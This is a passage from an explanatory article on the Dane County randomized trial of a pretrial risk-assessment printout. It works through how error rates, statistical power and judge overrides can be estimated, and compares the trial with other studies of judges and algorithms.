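Suppose each group has 100 people, and 70 in each would have no NCA if given a signature bond. In the withheld group, the judge gives signature bonds to 50 of the 70, so the other 20 get unnecessary cash bail. In the shown group, the judge gives signature bonds to 53 of the 70, so 17 get unnecessary cash bail, three fewer because of the printout.

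Researchers can count the 50 and the 53, but they don't know the 70. They can still find the difference between the groups as long as that number is the same in both, which random assignment ensures apart from chance. If the true number were 80, the judge would have ordered unnecessary cash bail for 30 people in one group and 27 in the other, and the difference would still be three.

The general version takes a few lines of algebra. Let B be 1 if the person would have an NCA on a signature bond and 0 if not. As before, D(1) is the judge's decision with the printout and D(0) the decision without it, with 1 for cash bail and 0 for a signature bond. For either value of z, the error rate is:

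Error(z) = P(B = 1, D(z) = 0) + P(B = 0, D(z) = 1)

1. The missed risks, P(B = 1, D(z) = 0), are visible. They are the people who got a signature bond and then had an NCA.
2. The unnecessary cash bail orders, P(B = 0, D(z) = 1), are hidden. But everyone with B = 0 gets either a signature bond or cash bail, so P(B = 0) = P(B = 0, D(z) = 0) + P(B = 0, D(z) = 1).
3. Because of random assignment, P(B = 0) is the same with and without the printout. The right-hand side of step 2 must therefore be the same for z = 1 and z = 0.
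4. Setting the two versions equal and rearranging gives P(B = 0, D(1) = 1) − P(B = 0, D(0) = 1) = P(B = 0, D(0) = 0) − P(B = 0, D(1) = 0).

The left side of step 4 is the change in unnecessary cash bail, which is hidden. The right side contains only people who got signature bonds and had no NCA, and researchers can count them. Putting the two kinds of error together:

Error(1) − Error(0) = change in missed risks − change in signature bonds without an NCA

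So researchers can estimate how much the printout changed the error rate without knowing the error rate in either group.

The result depends on the printout affecting the defendant's behaviour only through the judge's order. That is doubtful in Dane County, where the pretrial office set supervision differently in the two groups. Suppose the judge's orders were identical in both groups, but supervision in the shown group prevented an NCA in 2 percent of all cases. Missed risks would fall by 2 percentage points and signature bonds without an NCA would rise by 2, so the formula would give a 4-point fall in errors with no change in the judge's decisions.

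### The calculation with first-year counts

The counts below come from Imai and colleagues, who used an earlier version of the data than Ben-Michael and colleagues did.

| Order and outcome | Withheld group (943 cases) | Shown group (948 cases) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then an NCA | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) | −1.1 points |
| Signature bond, no NCA | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) | +0.7 points |
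| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) | +0.4 points |

Missed risks fell by 1.1 points. Signature bonds without an NCA rose by 0.7 points, so unnecessary cash bail must have fallen by the same amount. The misclassification rate therefore fell by about 1.7 points (the two figures sum to 1.8 because of rounding).

Without the identification result, these counts could not establish whether showing the score raised or lowered the error rate. Anywhere from none to all of the cash bail orders could have been unnecessary, so the error rate could be between 22 and 48 percent in the withheld group and between 21 and 47 percent in the shown group. The change could be anything from a fall of 26 percentage points to a rise of 25.

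The 1.7-point fall has a standard error of 3.7 points, which gives a 95% interval from −9.0 to +5.5. A change of this size could easily be due to chance.

The later version of the data has the same counts of judges' orders as the earlier one but different outcomes. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe it as slightly updated, yet the share of people who missed a hearing is 18 percent, down from almost 30 percent in the earlier version, and the share with new criminal activity is 25 percent, down from 28. These revisions matter for measuring the accuracy of decisions but not for measuring agreement.

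### What the error rates showed

With the updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in misclassification, missed risks or unnecessary cash bail, either overall or among men, women, white arrestees or non-white arrestees. Their 2024 preprint gives similar results for missed hearings and violent arrests.

They also examined the judge's overrides. A judge who uses the printout well should follow good recommendations and override bad ones. One sign of this would be that seeing the printout leads him to give more signature bonds to people who were recommended for cash bail but would stay out of trouble. Again they found no significant change, and they concluded that the judge "does not necessarily override the PSA recommendations correctly", which is a weaker claim than that he overrides them badly.

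#### If the recommendation decided every case

In the trial, the recommendation alone never determined a defendant's order. Researchers can still compare its errors with the judge's, but only within limits.

When the judge and the recommendation agree, they are right or wrong together, so only the cases where they disagree can show which is more accurate. In the withheld group, the judge gave 195 people a signature bond when the recommendation was cash bail, and gave 89 people cash bail when the recommendation was a signature bond. Outcomes are known only for the 195.

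Suppose 65 of the 195 had an NCA (an invented number). Following the recommendation would have avoided those 65 missed risks but added 130 unnecessary cash bail orders. It would also have given signature bonds to the 89, and we don't know how many of them would have had an NCA.

| Extra errors from following the recommendation in all 943 cases | If none of the 89 would have had an NCA | If all 89 would have |
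|---|---|---|
| Missed risks | −65 | +24 |
| Unnecessary cash bail | +41 | +130 |
| **All errors** | **−24** | **+154** |

The recommendation alone would produce more unnecessary cash bail than the judge, whatever the 89 would have done. It could produce more or fewer missed risks, and more or fewer errors overall.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data. Their limits are tighter than those in this example because their analysis also uses the shown group and facts about each person. The recommendation alone would have produced substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions, while the differences in missed risks were generally not significant. For non-white arrestees, the recommendation would also have had a significantly higher misclassification rate for NCA. When the researchers gave the same inputs to Llama 3, an open language model released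 in 2024, its decisions also produced far more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's.

Whether the judge did better than the recommendation alone depends on how much weight each type of error gets. For new criminal activity, Ben-Michael and colleagues could conclude with confidence that the judge was better only when one unnecessary cash bail order counts at least 1.78 times as much as one missed risk. With equal weights, the comparison is inconclusive. In the preprint, the thresholds are 1.63 for missed hearings and 0.35 for violent arrests. The recommendation alone was not clearly better at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

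Following the DMF's recommendations would lead to more unnecessary cash bail, but this is not good evidence that the PSA predicts badly. The DMF recommended cash bail for 36 percent of people, while the judge ordered it for 25 percent without the printout, so following the recommendations would increase necessary cash bail too. The county could reduce both by raising the cut-off for recommending cash bail, without changing the PSA's predictions.

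Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the cases where showing the printout would help most. The best rule they found was to show it only when a person had the violence flag and relatively high scores for missed hearings and new arrests. Compared with never showing it, this rule would lower the misclassification rate by only about 1 point.

### How much the null result rules out

Ben-Michael and colleagues' estimates are not precise enough to detect a change of the size the printout could plausibly have caused, although the researchers call them relatively precise.

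If showing the printout only ever moved the judge towards the recommendation, it changed about 5.6 percent of decisions. Each changed decision can fix or create one error, so the printout could have lowered or raised the error rate by at most about 5.6 percentage points.

The interval from the earlier data, −9.0 to +5.5, covers almost all of that range. The interval from the updated data is almost as wide. The researchers' code gives a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the interval extends about 7 points on either side of the estimate.

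Let q be the share of changed decisions in which the recommendation was right. Then:

Change in error rate = 5.6 × (1 − 2q)

| Changed decisions in which the recommendation was right | Change in error rate |
|---|---|
| None | +5.6 points |
| 40% | +1.1 points |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | −1.1 points |
| All | −5.6 points |

Every row except the first lies inside the interval, and the first is outside it by a tenth of a point. The trial's first year therefore provides almost no evidence on whether the changed decisions were good.

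A change in the error rate had to be at least about 10.4 points, nearly twice the ceiling, for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Even if the recommendation had been right every time it changed the judge's mind, the trial would have had only about a one in three chance of a significant result. With all thirty months of data, the smallest detectable change would still be around 7 points.

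Suppose the recommendation was right in 60 percent of the changed decisions, a respectable rate. A trial would need about 160,000 cases to detect the resulting fall of 1.1 points, which would take Dane County 86 years at its first-year pace.

The same cases gave clear evidence about agreement because a match depends only on the judge's order and the recommendation. An error also depends on the person's later behaviour, and most of the variation in errors comes from people whose orders the printout didn't affect. If the group whose judges saw the printout happens to include a few more people who would stay out of trouble, its error rate looks lower for that reason alone.

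The ceiling of 5.6 points is uncertain. The interval for the agreement shift extends to 9.7 points, so the error rate could have changed by as much as that. The trial would have had about a three in four chance of detecting a change that large. The ceiling would also be too low if the printout moved some decisions away from the recommendation, because it would then have changed more than 5.6 percent of decisions.

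*Man and machine* calls the trial "reasonably powered" and infers from its null result that this kind of tool is far from transforming criminal justice. That is probably right for the PSA in Dane County, but the agreement rate is better evidence for it than the null result. The printout changes about one decision in 18, which is too few to transform a court's decisions, however good the changes are.

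### New arrests, missed hearings and days in jail

In the trial's final report, Danser and colleagues found that new criminal activity occurred in 28 percent of cases with the printout and 27 percent without it. They found no statistically significant difference in missed hearings, arrests for violent offences, days in jail before the case ended, or measures of racial fairness.

Danser and colleagues write that the PSA-DMF caused no harms and "simply had no effect". The figures don't support a claim that strong. With around 6,000 cases, the 1-point difference in NCA has a standard error of a little over 1 point, so the confidence interval runs from about −1 to 3 points. The trial therefore can't rule out an increase of 2 points, which would matter to a county, though the difference is not evidence that the printout caused more crime.

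The researchers suggest two explanations for the lack of change, and they describe both as their best guesses.

#### Weak prediction

The PSA may have been poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County. Among people who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended, the rate of missed hearings rose only modestly as the FTA score rose. The results for new arrests and violent arrests were similar. If someone with a score of 5 is only slightly more likely to miss court than someone with a score of 2, a judge gains little by following the score more closely.

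This evidence also has a weakness, because people with high scores who were released may have been safer than their scores indicated. The judge may have heard something reassuring about them and set terms they could meet. That would make the rates at different scores look more alike than if everyone had been released.

Studies elsewhere suggest that tools of this kind have moderate predictive power. *Man and machine* cites a review by Desmarais and colleagues, which found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't, counting ties as half. A coin flip would score 0.5 and a perfect tool would score 1.

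#### Bail that rarely changes behaviour

The other explanation is that the judge's choice between a signature bond and cash bail seldom affects how arrested people behave. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5 percent would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way under either.

If few people respond to bail and the printout changes few decisions, any effect on new arrests would be practically undetectable. In the first year, the printout led to about 30 more cash bail orders per 1,000 people among those recommended for cash bail, and about 22 fewer among those recommended for a signature bond. If 5 percent of the people affected in each group would respond to bail, the extra cash bail orders would prevent 1.5 people from misbehaving, and the extra signature bonds would allow 1.1 people to misbehave. The net reduction would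 be 0.4 people per 1,000, which is too small for a trial in a single county to detect.

If the PSA predicts badly, a better tool might help a county, but if bail rarely changes behaviour, even a perfect tool could do little to reduce missed hearings or new arrests through the bail decision. It could still spare people bail that achieves nothing. However, the final report found no change in days in jail either, so there is no sign that the printout did this on balance.

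### A city where most judges' overrides made things worse

The Dane County results might suggest letting judges decide on their own, but Angelova and colleagues viewed judges much less favourably in their study of a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first places in the United States to use a pretrial risk assessment.

Those judges all received the score and often went against it. Because access to the score was not randomised, the researchers relied on the court's nearly random assignment of defendants to judges.

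The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 percent of defendants, and 18 percent of those released miss court or are arrested again (invented figures). If that figure would have been 16 percent had the court released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores, the judge's overrides led to more missed court dates or arrests. Holding the release rate fixed avoids marking a judge down just for being lenient.

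This comparison also has the hidden-outcome problem, because the judge detained some people whom the algorithm would have released. Angelova and colleagues estimate the missing outcomes by comparing judges. Suppose that among people with low scores, judges who release 70 percent see misconduct in 12 percent of those they release, judges who release 80 percent see 13 percent, and judges who release 90 percent see 14 percent. Extending the line gives an estimate of 15 percent if a judge released everyone in the group. This method assumes that the same trend continues beyond the most lenient judges. The Dane County comparison doesn't need that assumption.

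In one study, judges' overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent made overrides that were no better than random.

The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for people who looked similar in the data, so their advantage seems to come from facts the algorithm didn't have. After an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent offense while on release, the other judges became more likely to detain people with low risk scores, while the 10 percent mostly ignored the event. They were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

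*Man and machine* reports on 62 judges, so the best 10 percent are only about six people. Their results suggest that some judges can improve on an algorithm, but six people are too few to show much about what kind of person can.

These findings conflict less directly with the Dane County ones than it might seem. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm to release the same share of defendants as each judge did, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation at the county's cut-off, which was much stricter than the judge. A fairer test of the PSA's predictions would use a cut-off that produces cash bail as often as the judge did, and Ben-Michael and colleagues' method could be used to test such a rule on the existing data. Commissioner Hanson might also resemble the six strong judges more than the other 56, though a trial with one main judge can't establish this.

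Even in the mid-Atlantic city, a modest rise in agreement would reduce misconduct only slightly. Replacing the judges' choices of whom to release with the algorithm's would lower misconduct there by roughly 2.4 points. In Dane County, the printout removed about a fifth of judges' disagreements with the algorithm. If a similar printout in the city achieved a fifth of that 2.4-point reduction, misconduct would fall by about half a point.

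### Judges who follow release recommendations more often

Judges varied widely in how often they followed a risk assessment tool's recommendations to release defendants, according to *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a RAND study by Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024). Fifteen percent of judges followed fewer than 40 percent of them, and 22 percent followed more than 70 percent.

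Judges who followed the tool's recommendations at high rates released more than three times as many defendants as judges who followed them at low rates. But recidivism rates were no different between people assigned to the two groups of judges, and racial disparities in detention were smaller where judges followed the recommendations more often. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the reluctant judges followed the tool more often, courts could release more people without affecting public safety.

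This is the most encouraging evidence for agreement, though it is really about release. A judge who often follows recommendations to release people necessarily releases many people, and might have released just as many without any tool. If defendants reach the two sets of judges more or less by chance, the comparison is a good reason to think the stricter judges could safely detain fewer people. It doesn't show that giving them a score, or urging them to trust it, would make them do so.

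It also provides little evidence about following recommendations for detention or cash bail. In Dane County, more than half of the rise in agreement came from additional cash bail orders.

### Why more agreement helps in some courts and not others

More agreement reduces errors when the recommendation is right more often than the judge in the cases where they disagree. The tool's overall accuracy is a poor guide to this. A tool can predict well on average and still be wrong in most of the disagreements if judges override it only when a defender gives them a good reason, and more agreement would then make decisions worse. The same tool would improve decisions through more agreement in a court where judges override it because of the last alarming case they heard.

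The cut-off and the weight people give to each kind of error also matter. If unnecessary cash bail and a missed risk count equally, cash bail is the better choice only for someone more than 50 percent likely to misbehave on a signature bond. If a missed risk counts three times as much, the threshold falls to 25 percent. In general, if unnecessary cash bail counts ℓ times as much as a missed risk, the threshold is ℓ/(1 + ℓ).

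In the first-year data, 29 percent of people given a signature bond had an NCA. Few groups of arrestees are likely to have an NCA rate above 50 percent, so if both kinds of error are weighted equally, many cash bail recommendations may be wrong even when the PSA has correctly identified someone as riskier than average. Following those recommendations would then raise the misclassification rate.

Invented outcomes for the changed decisions in Dane County illustrate this. Suppose 12 of the 30 people who got cash bail because of the printout would have had an NCA if given a signature bond instead, and 6 of the 22 who got a signature bond because of the printout had an NCA.

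| Decisions changed by the printout, per 1,000 people | Errors fixed | Errors created | Net change, equal weights | Net change, missed risk counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 moved to cash bail | 12 missed risks | 18 unnecessary cash bail orders | +6 | −18 |
| 22 moved to a signature bond | 16 unnecessary cash bail orders | 6 missed risks | −10 | +2 |
| **Total** | | | **−4** | **−16** |

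If both kinds of error count equally, the printout does good when it makes the judge more lenient with some people and harm when it makes him stricter with others. If missed risks count three times as much, the added strictness does good and the added leniency does harm. A public defender and a prosecutor could therefore accept every number in the table and still disagree about which of these changes is an improvement.

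Whether more agreement means better decisions also depends on local law. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges were supposed to consider the risks of missed hearings and new arrests, and the algorithm predicted both. In Dane County, a judge could be legally right to reject a cash bail recommendation that was based only on the risk of new arrests, even if the person was later arrested and the decision counted as a mistake in the error rate.
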